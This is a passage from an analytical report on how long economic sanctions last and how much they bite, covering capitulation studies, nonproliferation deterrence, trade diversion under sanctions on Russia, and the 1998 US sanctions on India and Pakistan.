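Caetano and colleagues link capitulation to how globalised and democratic the target is. Felbermayr and colleagues repeat this in their review as a finding about democracy and "overall trade openness". Caetano and colleagues didn't test whether open, democratic senders give up because their exporters want to trade again.

The openness measure is an index of a country's policies and institutions, including tariffs and trade agreements but also press freedom, education spending and membership of international organisations. A separate index of actual flows and activities had no detectable effect on capitulation. Neither index measures trade between the target and the sender, which is what matters to the sender's exporters.

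The paper's estimates and its discussion of them show that senders were less likely to capitulate when the target was more democratic, though the evidence for this is weak. The abstract states the opposite, that more democracy raises the probability of capitulation.

The table converts some of the paper's estimates into changes in odds, so a figure of 2 means the odds double. The odds are the chance that a sanction ends in the stated way during a year, divided by the chance that it continues.

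| Factor | Odds of capitulation | Odds of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Target 10 points higher on the policy index | × 1.6 | No clear effect |
| Target 10 points higher on the index of actual flows | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Target 10 points higher on the democracy scale | × 0.6 (weak evidence) | × 1.3 (weak evidence) |
| Trade sanctions alone, compared with a mixed package | × 3.4 | × 1.6 |
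| Financial sanctions alone, compared with a mixed package | No clear effect | × 2.3 |
| Travel sanctions alone, compared with a mixed package | × 5.2 | No clear effect |
| United States as sender, compared with other single states | × 0.35 | × 0.5 |
| UN as sender, compared with single states other than the US | × 0.15 | No clear effect |

A ten-point increase on the 100-point policy index would raise a yearly capitulation rate of 3.5% to between 5% and 6%. The estimate is imprecise, though, and the data are consistent with anything from a 10% increase in the odds of capitulation to more than a doubling. Caetano and colleagues suggest that well-integrated countries have better reputations and more partners to help them bear the costs. That is plausible, but the index is too broad to separate the effect of reputation from that of trade.

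The results by type of sanction come closer to testing the lobbying theory. Senders were far more likely to capitulate on trade sanctions alone than on mixed packages, as one would expect if exporters' losses drive repeal. But they were even more likely to capitulate on travel bans, which cost exporters almost nothing. Perhaps a government that imposes only a travel ban doesn't care much about the dispute. The travel-ban estimate also seems to conflict with Felbermayr and colleagues' review, which states that senders are less likely to lift travel sanctions.

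The odds that a sender would capitulate were about 5.5 times as high in the first two years as after the eighth, and about three times as high in the third and fourth. This appears to count against Drezner's expectation that pressure from exporters builds over time, but the same pattern could arise if some sanctions are short-lived from the start and others are not. If half of all sanctions have a median life of six months and half a median life of ten years, the group's hazard rate falls from 0.73 per year at the start to about 0.16 after two years because most of the short ones have ended, even though no individual sender has become more determined.

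### States that the threat deterred

All these studies start with sanctions already imposed. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that sanctions for seeking nuclear weapons work mainly by deterring governments from starting a programme. In the late 1970s the US Congress passed laws that made the threat credible, and the United States began to impose such sanctions regularly. Since then, Miller finds, sanctions have failed to halt programmes already under way but have deterred states that depended on the United States from starting one. Only insulated, inward-looking regimes went ahead, so the sanctions imposed fell on the targets least likely to give in.

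A hypothetical example shows how misleading that record could be. Twenty states consider building a bomb. The threat of sanctions deters the 15 that depend most on the sender. The other five go ahead, the sender sanctions all of them, and one gives up. The success rate of imposed sanctions is 20%, although the policy stopped 16 of the 20 states.

The record would look the same if those 15 states had never wanted a bomb, so a low success rate is consistent with Miller's argument but doesn't support it. A change over time that depends on vulnerability would support it. If Miller is right, states with close ties to the United States should have become less likely to start programmes after the late 1970s, while states without such ties should have changed much less.

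Miller's statistical analysis of a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 supports the argument. Comparing vulnerable states with others before and after the change also helps rule out causes that affected every state, such as a general loss of interest in nuclear weapons.

Miller's evidence does less to rule out causes that affected dependent states in particular. Miller counts reliance on the United States for security as well as for trade, and a state under American protection has less reason to build its own bomb. Many of those alliances were older than the sanctions laws, so protection alone doesn't explain the timing. But a state that gave up the idea of building a bomb may have feared losing American troops more than American trade. Other things also changed in the 1970s. For example, the countries that sold nuclear equipment tightened their rules, which made a programme harder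 to start whatever the penalty.

Miller also examined South Korea and Taiwan, which had both begun weapons work before the threat became credible. Their cases are good evidence that a dependent state will respond to US pressure, but weaker evidence that the threat deters states from starting weapons work. They are also weaker evidence that economic sanctions changed either government's mind, since both relied on the United States for their defence.

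Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that although power reactors give a country the skills to build a bomb sooner, they also make a secret weapons programme easier to detect and sanctions more costly, which limits the odds of proliferation. This gives some support to the idea that vulnerability to sanctions restrains states, but the effect of costlier sanctions is hard to separate from the effect of easier detection.

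Other specialists have received the argument well. In a roundtable on Miller's later book at ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, Matthew Fuhrmann took the argument to imply that the world would otherwise have far more than nine nuclear powers. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction, because nobody can observe that world.

CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019) lists three conditions for this kind of deterrence: the threat must be credible, the harm from sanctions must outweigh the benefits of seeking the weapon, and the government must believe it can avoid sanctions by not seeking it. A sender that keeps sanctions in place whatever the target does may therefore weaken the next threat, even though it looks tough.

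If Miller is right, the typical duration of nonproliferation sanctions is a poor guide to how long sanctions on a different kind of violator would last. Insulated regimes trade little with the sender, so the sender loses almost nothing by keeping sanctions on them for decades. Sanctions on one of the sender's largest trading partners would hurt both sides more, and the sender might lift them sooner. A small state that depends on a large sender could not expect sanctions to be lifted early for this reason, because the lost trade would do the sender little harm.

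### Gaps in the data

None of these datasets measures enforcement. The Global Sanctions Database has no detail on products or industries, so a ban on one kind of machine and a ban on half of all exports can both appear as partial trade sanctions. It may also not show when a sender starts granting most licence applications or stops inspecting cargo. Attia and Grauvogel's dataset captures formal changes better, because official documents record amendments and partial relief, but governments rarely announce in such documents that they have stopped enforcing a sanction. Grauvogel and Attia (2020) criticise research that treats termination as a bargain between states, because it misses how sanctions move between easing, stagnation and renewed pressure.

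Duration studies therefore estimate legal life, and the decay of bite in the deterrence formula needs other evidence.

The studies also don't treat breaches of safety rules as a separate category. The Global Sanctions Database sorts cases by nine objectives, such as defending human rights, ending a war or changing a specific policy, but none is enforcing a safety or arms control commitment. A sanction for a nuclear test is therefore grouped with disputes that have nothing to do with weapons. Miller's list of American nonproliferation sanctions is much more relevant, but it covers only one sender and one kind of weapon. The Global Sanctions Database covers only sanctions on countries, so it can't show how long penalties on companies last.

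A better dataset would start from breaches rather than sanctions, because senders ignore some breaches. If they sanction six breaches out of ten, and half of those sanctions last more than five years, a study of sanctions will report that half last that long, but a violator's chance of facing more than five years of sanctions is only 30%.

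## Trade records while sanctions are in force

Trade figures come closer than duration studies to measuring a sanction's effect, because customs offices count the goods traded regardless of what the law says. But the figures are easy to misread. Trade between two countries may fall because one of them is in recession, or hold steady when it would have doubled without the sanction.

### Estimating the missing trade

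Economists therefore estimate how much two countries would have traded without the sanction. They use a gravity model, named after Newton's law of gravity, which predicts more trade between larger economies and less between distant ones. Factors such as a common language or a trade agreement also raise the prediction. Recent versions replace most of these measurements with three broad adjustments, which account for everything permanent about the pair of countries, everything that affects the exporter in a given year, and everything that affects the importer in that year.

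Suppose one country sold another $100 million of goods a year before sanctioning it and sells $60 million a year afterwards. Over the same period, its sales to other countries grew by 20%, while the target's purchases from other countries fell by 10%. Without the sanction, sales would have been about $108 million (100 × 1.2 × 0.9). The sanction therefore cut trade by 44%, rather than the 40% in the raw figures.

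Kwon, Nagengast and colleagues (2026), in *From Imposition to Lifting*, applied a model of this kind to 795 country pairs in which one country had imposed complete trade sanctions on the other and lifted them before 2019. While in force, the sanctions cut trade between the two countries by 58% on average. Older methods give only 38% on the same data, partly because they put too much weight on mild cases. But the data are consistent with a cut of about 19% to 78%, a range that includes the older estimate.

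Much trade continues even under a formally complete ban. Kwon and colleagues suggest that some members of a coalition obtain waivers and others don't fully enforce the ban. The 58% figure excludes country pairs in years when they had no trade. In a separate test, sanctions made it 4.3 percentage points more likely that two countries that had been trading would stop entirely.

The same team found no significant effect on total trade from partial trade bans, or from financial, arms and travel sanctions. These measures may do little, or they may block goods that make up too small a share of trade to affect the total. A ban on one kind of chip, for example, could cripple a weapons programme without changing a country's imports by even 1%. Complete embargoes are now rare, so total trade is a poor guide to the effects of most current sanctions.

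Under complete sanctions, trade in dual-use manufactured goods fell by about half, while trade in mining products did not fall significantly. Kwon and colleagues link the mining result to common exemptions for energy.

### Losses that grow and losses that last

On average, trade losses, measured as the gap between actual and predicted trade, grow the longer a sanction is in force. If profit pulled the two sides back together during that time, the losses should shrink. *Timing the Impact of Sanctions on Trade* (Dai, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2021) found this growth, and Kwon and colleagues found larger losses after about five years. Part of the growth could be a sorting effect, because senders may lift their weakest sanctions first and leave the strict ones. But losses also generally grew with time within the group of sanctions that lasted seven to 14 years, which sorting explains less well.

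These estimates cover only the target's trade with the sender, whereas the decay rate in the deterrence formula applies to everything the target loses. A target that finds a new supplier may buy even less from the old one. Its trade with the sender can therefore keep falling while it adapts and the sanctions hurt it less, so a growing loss of that trade is not necessarily evidence against the decay rate.

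Dai and colleagues found that trade starts to fall before a sanction officially begins, presumably because firms expect it, but Kwon and colleagues detected no clear drop in advance. Dai and colleagues also found that trade stays below its expected level for roughly eight years after a sanction ends. Kwon and colleagues, using a newer method, found that it returns to near its old level within about a year.

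The newer average combines short and long sanctions, which were followed by very different changes in trade. After sanctions of up to six years, trade rose above its earlier level. After longer ones it stayed below that level, although the estimated shortfall is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The difference between the two groups is clearer. Relative to its level before the sanction, trade was about 57% lower after long sanctions than after short ones, after adjustment for other characteristics of the countries and the dispute. One episode may account for much of this difference, because more than half of the observations of long sanctions in force come from a single group of country pairs whose sanctions started and ended in the same years.

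The likely reasons are commercial. *How trade sanctions affect bilateral trade while they are in force* (Kwon, Nagengast and colleagues, 2026) points to business relationships that weaken and supply chains that move permanently to other countries. Trade recovers better when both countries belong to the World Trade Organization, possibly because its rules make re-entry cheaper and more predictable.

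Trade seems to return after a short sanction, but this is far less certain after a long one. That limits how much lasting losses can add to deterrence. A violator that expects the sender to give up within two years can probably expect its trade to return too. One that expects ten years of sanctions should also expect some further years of poor trade after they end.

Weak evidence also suggests that trade recovers less after sanctions that failed than after those that at least partly succeeded. A violator that holds out until the sanctions end may keep what it gained by cheating but still lose many of its old customers.

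### Who replaces the lost trade

In *Busted Sanctions*, the American political scientist Bryan Early studies the countries that help a target replace what it has lost, which he calls sanctions busters. He finds that they help through trade or aid. Private firms conduct most of the trade, for profit, and their governments protect or encourage them. Aid costs money, so a government gives it on a large scale only if it has a strong political motive and cash to spare, and usually only if profitable trade isn't workable. Soviet support for Cuba met all these conditions.

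Across 96 cases of American sanctions between 1950 and 2002, Early found that countries that undermined the sanctions through trade tended to have large, open economies, to be near the target and to have traded with it already. American allies were far more likely than other countries to do this. He argues this is because the alliance gives a government political cover for its traders. The United Arab Emirates had long been a route for American goods into Iran, and this trade grew faster after the country formed a military alliance with the United States in 1994.

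Early's *Sleeping With Your Friends' Enemies* had already found the same pattern among allies in 77 cases from 1950 to 1990, and more support for commercial motives than for political ones. The two studies cover heavily overlapping periods, so they do not independently confirm each other.

In *Why Sanctions Busting Leads to Broken Sanctions Policies* (Cato Unbound, 2014), Early reports that sanctions are much less likely to succeed if even one country undermines them by trading extensively with the target. Earlier studies of foreign patrons had produced inconsistent results. Early looked instead at all the aid a target received, and found that sanctions were less likely to succeed when the total rose and more likely to succeed when it dropped suddenly.

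It is hard to tell whether sanctions busting causes sanctions to fail or the reverse. Traders may prefer to invest in a target that they expect to hold out. A sanction that is failing slowly also gives them longer to build up their business, and failed American sanctions lasted almost nine years on average. Either could make busting look more harmful to sanctions than it is. The history of the UAE's trade makes some causal effect believable, but one case isn't enough to estimate how large the effect usually is.

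Felbermayr and colleagues cite an estimate that trade between targets and third countries falls on average, because the sender puts pressure on those countries too. This seems to contradict Early's finding, but they can both hold if most third countries cut their trade with the target while a few expand theirs a great deal. Two or three large partners may be enough for the target.

Firms in third countries that replace the target's lost trade know that it has few alternatives, so, as Early explains, they charge it more for its imports and pay it less for its exports. Once the first disruption is over, these worse prices cause much of the remaining economic harm.

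### Russia since 2022

Russia was under sanctions well before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Crozet and Hinz (2016) estimated that the sanctions and counter-sanctions between Russia and 37 countries over Ukraine reduced trade by $60.2 billion between 2014 and mid-2015. The measures that followed the invasion were much broader and affected Russia's oil sales and electronics imports in very different ways.

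China and India bought 26% of Russia's crude oil exports in 2021 and close to 75% in early 2023, according to an estimate that Felbermayr and colleagues quote. European countries, previously the largest buyers, had almost stopped buying it. The change in shares exaggerates how much oil Russia redirected to new buyers. For example, if Russia sold 50 barrels to Europe, 26 to China and India, and 24 elsewhere, and Europe then stopped buying while the others bought the same amount as before, the share of China and India would double to 52% even though Russia had lost half its sales.

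A rise to 75% still implies that Russia did redirect a good deal of trade, and Felbermayr and colleagues judge that this made up for a significant fraction of the trade it lost with the sanctioning states. But the new buyers paid less. If Russia sold as many barrels as before at $60 instead of $80, its oil revenue would fall by a quarter. That loss would shrink if the discount narrowed, even if no government changed its rules.

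The senders partly intended this outcome. From December 2022 the European Union (EU) banned most seaborne imports of Russian crude, but the G7 countries let their companies ship and insure it for buyers elsewhere who paid no more than $60 a barrel. They wanted to reduce Russia's earnings without causing a worldwide shortage. A cargo that went to India under this cap therefore complied with the sanctions.

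Sanctions continued to tighten as the trade shifted. In October 2025, more than three and a half years after the invasion, the United States sanctioned Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies, and the EU adopted its nineteenth sanctions package. The oil shares from early 2023 predate these steps, so they can't show how buyers responded.

Electronics were harder to replace, because many of the chips Russia wanted came from companies in the sanctioning countries. Russia's imports of controlled electronics fell steeply in the months after the invasion. Much of that decline then reversed as traders in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the UAE bought parts and sent them on to Russia, where buyers paid well above pre-war prices. Because of those higher prices, the recovery in value overstates the recovery in quantity. If spending returned to 90% of its old level but each chip cost 50%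 more, Russia would get only 60% as many chips as before.

The USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, calls China the "decisive enabler" of sanctions evasion by America's adversaries. The commission's job is to look for risks from China, which may colour its judgement. The word "evasion" can also obscure which trade breaks American export rules. A Chinese trader who resells controlled American chips to Russia breaks them, but a Chinese company that sells Russia goods it designed itself and made without American technology generally does not.

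In one estimate by Felbermayr and colleagues, the cost of Russia's trade with China, India and Turkey fell so much after the invasion that Russia's gains could exceed its losses from reduced trade with the sanctioning countries. This probably overstates how well Russia has done, because researchers infer trade costs from the amount of trade. A German machine that reaches Russia through a Turkish dealer can make trade between Turkey and Russia look cheaper, even though the Russian buyer has paid an extra dealer for a machine it used to buy directly.

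### Diverted, smuggled or lawfully resumed

Reports that trade has "recovered" can describe three different situations. The earlier machine tool example, again with invented figures, helps to separate them. Before its neighbour's ban, the country spent $100 million a year on 100 tools at $1 million each.

| Trade after the ban | Tools a year | Price of each | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverted to another country's producers | 90 | $1.1 million | $99 million |
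| Smuggled through a third country | 50 | $1.6 million | $80 million |
| Lawfully resumed under licence | 80 | $1 million | $80 million |

When trade is diverted, the target buys similar tools from a country that never joined the sanction. The neighbour enforces its ban perfectly, but the target loses only ten tools and pays a little more for the rest. Stricter policing at the neighbour's border would not help, so the neighbour would have to persuade or threaten the other supplier to stop selling.

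Smuggled tools come from the neighbour's own factories, through a dealer who lies about their destination. The target gets half as many tools as before and pays 60% more for each, so the ban still hurts. Better enforcement could make it hurt more, for example if the neighbour checked where its exports ended up.

Trade resumes lawfully only when the neighbour decides to allow it. It is then worth $80 million, as in the smuggling case, but the target gets 30 more tools and pays the old price. This is the only one of the three situations in which the sender has relented, so it is the best evidence for the view that profit weakens a government's resolve. By that standard, the shift of Russian oil to Asia shows that the target and its new customers adapted, not that Europe gave in.

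Customs records often don't distinguish between these situations, because they list the declared destination and not the final user. Early describes an example from 2012, after the EU cut Iran off from SWIFT, the network banks use for international payments. Turkey paid for Iranian gas in its own currency, and Iranians spent the money on Turkish gold, which international sanctions did not cover. Turkey's gold exports to Iran reached $1.8 billion in July.

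The trade attracted bad publicity, and the gold began to travel through Dubai, mostly in couriers' hand luggage. Turkey's recorded gold exports to the UAE rose from $7 million in July to $1.9 billion in August. Anyone who checked only recorded exports to Iran would have thought the trade was ending. The United States later adopted sanctions against those who traded precious metals with Iran, so shipments that had been a lawful way around the sanctions could bring a penalty a year later.

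When an importer publishes no trade data, researchers can sometimes use its partners' export figures to find out what it bought. The trade data that Kwon and colleagues used rely partly on this method. It became more important for studying Russia in 2022, when the Russian government stopped publishing detailed trade statistics. The method works badly when both sides want to hide the trade, and USCC lists China's opaque customs system among the obstacles to enforcement. Even accurate customs records leave out engineering advice, loans and downloaded software, because these don't pass through a port.

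## India and Pakistan after their nuclear tests

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and the United States imposed sanctions under a law that gave the president no power to waive them. Congress began to undo the sanctions within two months. Few penalties for a nuclear test have eased as quickly as those on export credit and bank loans. Other penalties for the same tests lasted more than three years, and controls on nuclear trade with India, which date from an earlier test, lasted for decades.

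### Penalties before 1998

India first tested a nuclear device in 1974 and called the explosion peaceful. According to South Asian Voices, an online magazine on the region's security, the test drew wide condemnation and led to the creation of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group's members agree on common rules for exporting nuclear equipment and fuel. From 1992 they generally refused to supply any country outside the five recognised nuclear powers unless it opened all its nuclear plants to international inspectors. India refused, so it lost access to most of the world market for reactors and uranium.

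Pakistan's penalties came from the United States, which applied them on and off. The Symington Amendment of 1976 bars most US aid to countries that import uranium enrichment equipment without international safeguards. The United States applied it in April 1979, after finding that Pakistan was secretly building an enrichment plant. Soviet troops invaded neighbouring Afghanistan that December, and Washington wanted Pakistan's help against them. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Pakistan's Sanction Waivers* (2001), Congress set the amendment aside in 1981 on national security grounds. Pakistan kept its plant and received a six-year American aid programme worth $3.2 billion.

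In 1985 Congress added the Pressler Amendment, which allowed aid and arms sales to continue only if the president certified each year that Pakistan had no nuclear device. Presidents did so until October 1989. The last Soviet troops had left Afghanistan that February, and in October 1990 President George H. W. Bush declined to certify. The United States then withheld 28 F-16 fighters that Pakistan had partly paid for, and Pakistan waited eight years for compensation.

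Commercial interests explain very little of this. The United States spent billions on Pakistan after it dropped the first penalty, and it gave up a large aircraft sale when it brought the penalties back. The timing fits the Afghan war much better. But Pakistan's weapons programme had also advanced by 1990, so a president would have found the certificate harder to sign even if the war had continued.

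### A law without a waiver

The law that applied in 1998 was the Glenn Amendment, named after Senator John Glenn. Congress first passed it in 1977 and rewrote it in 1994. Grimmett (1999), in *Nuclear Sanctions*, sets out the seven penalties it required if a country outside the five recognised nuclear powers exploded a nuclear device. The US government had to:

- end foreign aid, except food and humanitarian help
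- end arms sales and cancel licences for private arms exports
- end military financing
- refuse credit and loan guarantees
- oppose loans from international lenders such as the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF)
- forbid American banks to lend to the country's government
- ban exports of certain dual-use goods

The president could delay the penalties for 30 days of congressional session, but he could waive them only if Congress passed another law. The amendment also had no provisions for ending them or for easing them in return for concessions.

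Leonard Weiss, who had been Glenn's senior aide, later explained that Congress withheld the waiver in 1981 because it feared President Reagan would excuse a Pakistani test for the sake of the war in Afghanistan. *The Economic Impacts of the 1998 Sanctions on India and Pakistan* (Morrow and Carriere, 1999) reports his explanation.

### From the tests to the waivers

India tested on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan on 28 and 30 May. President Clinton ordered sanctions under the Glenn Amendment on India on 13 May and on Pakistan on 30 May, without using the delay the law allowed. Nobody had applied the law before, and officials took until 18 June to announce what it would mean in practice. They never issued the order on bank loans, so that penalty, one of seven, never fully took effect.

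Congress began easing the sanctions before they were all in place. On 9 July the Senate voted 98–0 to exempt farm export credit until the end of September 1999, and Clinton signed the exemption on 14 July. An early version would also have let the president waive other penalties, but Glenn threatened to block it. On 15 July, while Glenn was away training for a space shuttle flight, the Senate adopted much the same waiver proposal, known as the Brownback Amendment after Senator Sam Brownback of Kansas.

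The Brownback Amendment became law on 21 October. For one year it let the president waive the penalties on aid, government credit, international loans and bank lending, but not those on arms and dual-use exports.

Accounts of the first waiver give different dates because Clinton announced it several weeks before he signed it. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Waives Many Test-Related Sanctions on India, Pakistan* dates the announcement to 6 November, and the White House's *Easing of Sanctions on India and Pakistan* (1998) followed a day later. Neither the announcement nor the White House document had legal force. The waiver took legal form in the White House's *Presidential Determination No. 99–7* (1998), which Clinton signed on 1 December. It reopened most government export credit to India and allowed the United States to support the loans Pakistan needed from the IMF and other lenders. The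 Commerce Department did not publish its detailed export restrictions until 19 November, after the White House had announced relief from other penalties.

In October 1999 Congress replaced the one-year waiver authority with a permanent one, often called Brownback II. It covered every Glenn penalty and the older Symington and Pressler penalties on Pakistan. Any waiver would lapse if the country tested again. Clinton waived only some of the penalties. President George W. Bush waived the rest on 22 September 2001, eleven days after the terrorist attacks on New York and Washington.

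### Who pressed for relief

American wheat growers were the first to seek relief from the sanctions. Pakistan was the largest foreign buyer of American white wheat and had arranged an auction for mid-July. It relied on US export credit, so American farmers could not compete unless Congress exempted that credit from the sanctions. According to the Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat*, hardly anyone in the House mentioned nuclear proliferation while voting on the exemption. Clinton signed it the day before the auction closed, and American farmers won the contract.

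Little money was at stake for the United States as a whole. The U.S. International Trade Commission's *Overview and Analysis of the Economic Impact of U.S. Sanctions* (1999) used a model of world trade to estimate that the Glenn penalties would cost the country $161 million, or about 60 cents per American, if they returned in full. In the model, cutting off farm credit worked like ending an export subsidy and left the country $27 million better off. Congress had begun by removing this penalty, the only one that, on this estimate, saved the country money. Drezner expected exporters' pressure to build over years, but the auction gave farmers a deadline, and Congress acted nine weeks after India's first tests.

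Other businesses wanted export credit back. Boeing told the commission that the sanctions had delayed a sale of airliners to a private Indian airline, and the energy company Enron had to wait for finance for a power plant. Several companies said foreign customers had come to see American firms as unreliable suppliers. The commission collected these accounts from the companies themselves by telephone, at a hearing and in letters, and didn't claim that they represented all exporters.

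Indian-Americans had gained influence in Washington more recently. Their population grew from 387,000 in 1980 to more than 1.2 million in 1997, and they gave generously to both parties. By mid-1999 the House had an India caucus of 115 members, over a quarter of the chamber. There were about a tenth as many Pakistani-Americans, and they had no such caucus. The administration avoided this disadvantage by seeking sanctions relief for Pakistan in the Senate and then having negotiators from the two houses settle the matter, so that the House did not vote on it separately.

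State Department officials also wanted relief. Karl Inderfurth, the department's senior official for South Asia, told a House subcommittee in June 1998 that ending farm credit conflicted with the law's humanitarian exceptions. A year later Stuart Eizenstat, another senior State Department official, reportedly told the House Agriculture Committee that the administration wanted permanent authority to waive every Glenn penalty. An early draft of Brownback II would have suspended the sanctions for five years, but the State Department preferred to let the president decide when to lift them, because he could then offer relief in return for concessions.

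That plan was weak because relief is a useful bargaining chip only if the target believes the sanctions will otherwise continue, and Congress kept showing that they wouldn't. It passed Brownback II even though India had just published plans for a nuclear force on land, at sea and in the air, and Pakistan had sent troops into Indian-held Kashmir. Pakistan's army overthrew the elected government the day before the House took up the bill, yet only one member of Congress spoke against lifting sanctions at that moment. South Asian Voices reports that India was content to wait for its isolation to fade.

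### What the sanctions cost

The sums at risk looked large at first. On 13 May the White House's *Potential Scope of India Sanctions* (1998) listed $3.8 billion in upcoming loans from international lenders and $4 billion in pending guarantees from the US Export-Import Bank, which finances foreign purchases of American goods. Most of this was prospective business. Morrow and Carriere estimate that the sanctions immediately affected about $500 million in exports that relied on the bank, with another $3.5 billion at risk if the sanctions had lasted. India lost much less in direct American aid, which the Arms Control Association puts at $12 million in grants and $9 million in housing guarantees from that year's programme, plus a few million dollars left over from earlier years.

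The larger losses came from private investors. Between April and June 1998, India's net inflow of capital was $4.2 billion lower than in the same months of 1997, a fall equal to about 1% of GDP. But the quarter began six weeks before the tests, and Morrow and Carriere name other possible causes: the Asian financial crisis, fear of war, and an Indian budget that worried investors.

To separate the effect of the sanctions from that of economic policy, Morrow and Carriere looked at how share prices moved on days with news about sanctions. Indian shares fell by almost 10% relative to the rest of Asia after officials announced the details in June, and rose by about 12% after the Senate voted for farm credit. But they ended the year 27% below their level at the time of the tests, compared with a 4% fall elsewhere in Asia, and didn't recover after Clinton lifted most of the financial penalties.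 Morrow and Carriere conclude that the sanctions mattered but that economic policy mattered more. India soon replaced the lost capital by selling more than $4 billion of bonds to Indians living abroad.

Pakistan suffered far more than India because it was already close to running out of foreign currency. It was still due $1.2 billion from an IMF loan, and the United States and its partners blocked the money. Pakistan's reserves fell from $1.4 billion in April to $458 million in early November. The government cut its growth forecast for the year to June 1999 from 6% to 3.1%. It had also made matters worse by freezing foreign-currency bank accounts on the day of the first test, which stopped Pakistanis abroad from sending money home.

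The U.S. International Trade Commission judged that the American sanctions had perhaps a small effect on Pakistan, and pointed out that the economy grew by 5.4% in 1998. This seems to contradict Morrow and Carriere, but the commission was trying to isolate the effect of what the United States did alone. The United States held less than 18% of the votes at the IMF and the World Bank, so it could block loans only with help from other members. The commission's growth figure may also describe the year to June 1998, for which Morrow and Carriere give a similar 5.3%. Nearly all of that year came before the tests, so in that case the figure would not show that Pakistan suffered little from the sanctions.

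Fourteen other countries also suspended aid to India or Pakistan, but only Japan's cuts were large, at $1.2 billion in loans to India and about $230 million to Pakistan. The coalition's joint opposition to new lending was the part of its response that hurt. Morrow and Carriere suggest that this kind of opposition may be easier to organise than trade sanctions, because no country knows in advance which of its exporters will lose.

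Pakistan's weakness also helped it get relief from sanctions. Senator Richard Lugar warned within days of its tests that an unstable Pakistan with nuclear weapons was not in America's interest, and others feared that a bankrupt government might sell its nuclear technology. In July the administration said it would not oppose talks on a new IMF loan. The United States became afraid to continue the sanctions because they hurt Pakistan so badly, whereas they did India too little harm to change much.

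### Too short a test

In June 1998 the United States asked India and Pakistan to sign the treaty banning nuclear tests immediately and without conditions, to stop making material for bombs, and not to deploy nuclear weapons. By November it had settled for much less. Both countries had stopped testing, promised to join the test ban by September 1999, and supported talks on a treaty to end production of bomb material. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Lifts Some India, Pakistan Sanctions* reported that officials saw progress in three of the four areas they considered necessary.

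Neither India nor Pakistan has signed the test ban treaty, and both kept their nuclear weapons. The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, which gave them an easy excuse not to sign. Neither has tested again, though, which is one of the things the United States had asked for. Most of the sanctions relief still counts as sender capitulation, because it came without the main concessions and was never withdrawn when the two countries didn't sign as promised.

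Morrow and Carriere decline to judge whether sanctions can change a nuclear state's policy, because the United States eased the penalties too quickly for a good test. Some of the harm would have taken years to appear, because the sanctions stopped new aid commitments but not payments on old ones, and the World Bank typically pays out a project loan over four to eight years. In the six months from April 1998, India received only 7% less foreign aid than a year earlier.

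To see how much the delay matters, suppose lenders commit $1 billion to a country each year and pay out each commitment in five equal annual parts. If they stop making commitments for good, the country loses $200 million in the first year, $400 million in the second and the full $1 billion in the fifth. If they stop for only six months, it never loses more than $100 million in a year. For such a penalty, the decay rate in the deterrence formula would be negative at first, because the loss grows with time. A sender that lifts the sanction early still suffers the political damage of imposing it but misses most of its effect.

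The threat of sanctions may have delayed India's tests even though it didn't prevent them. Ramaswamy Venkataraman, a former Indian president, said that India prepared a test in 1983, when he was defence minister, but shelved it because of international pressure. He said the same happened in 1995. This fits Miller's finding that sanctions work better as a threat than after they are imposed. Morrow and Carriere therefore wanted to keep the Glenn Amendment automatic, with waivers only by a new act of Congress. They thought the proposed five-year waiver would badly damage the credibility of the next threat.

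### The controls that stayed

The restrictions on arms and technology lasted much longer than those on credit and disrupted India's military. Frontline's *Out of the blacklist* (2001) reports that they delayed India's light combat aircraft, which needed American engines, and grounded the navy's Sea King helicopters after a British firm stopped supporting them on American instructions. When the sanctions ended, India's finance minister said they had "had no meaning" for the economy except for certain defence supplies. He had an obvious reason to play them down, since his own government had earlier put their cost in 1998 at about $1.5 billion.

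In November 1998 the Commerce Department also put more than 300 Indian and Pakistani organisations on the Entity List. Exporters need a licence to sell controlled American goods to any organisation on the list. For these organisations they needed one even for routine goods, and officials would normally refuse it. The department removed 51 Indian names in December 1999, began to approve most sales of routine goods in March 2000, and cut the list drastically in October 2001.

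India's main nuclear bodies stayed on the US Entity List. The US removed three of them on 16 January 2025: Indian Rare Earths, the Indira Gandhi Atomic Research Center and the Bhabha Atomic Research Center (Federal Register, 2025). It kept India's uninspected reactors on the list, along with its plants for reprocessing, enrichment and heavy water. Exporters still need a licence to sell to the three bodies if the goods are for nuclear explosives or uninspected nuclear work.

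The suppliers refused to sell India reactors and fuel until September 2008, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its inspection rule. India had agreed to open its civilian plants to inspectors but kept its military ones closed. A month later the United States passed a law approving a nuclear cooperation agreement with India.

| Measure against India | Main relief | Time in force |
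|---|---|---|
| No farm export credit | 14 July 1998 | 2 months |
| No other government export credit | 1 December 1998 | 6½ months |
| Opposition to international loans | 22 September 2001 | 3 years 4 months |
| No arms sales | 22 September 2001 | 3 years 4 months |
| No nuclear trade without full inspections | September 2008 | 16 years as a common rule, 34 years after the first test |
| Entity List entry for the Bhabha centre | 16 January 2025 | At least 26 years |

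The long durations of the suppliers' rule and the Entity List restrictions don't reflect only the response to the tests, because both measures are partly precautions. The rule applied to every country in India's position, and the list is meant to keep goods out of weapons programmes whether or not anyone has tested. Some Indian organisations were already on the list before May 1998. A listing also doesn't always stop trade. Bharat Electronics, a state-owned company, joined the list in 1997, and in the following year the Commerce Department reviewed 1,368 applications to export to it, worth $147 million, with a presumption of approval.

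Even so, the suppliers' refusal did India some harm for decades, and they made a demand that India never fully met. The refusal may have lasted because the group decides by consensus, so a single member could hold up an exemption, whereas relief from the Glenn penalties needed only a majority in Congress and the president's signature.

### Commerce or strategy

Commercial interests best explain the order in which the penalties were lifted. Restrictions on farm credit went first because an auction was days away, and those on export finance followed. In The Diplomat's *Looking Back*, former US Commerce Department official Raymond Vickery credits a coalition of businesses and Indian-Americans with persuading Congress to ease the sanctions. Vickery has advised businesses and may overrate their influence, but the congressional record supports his account for 1998.

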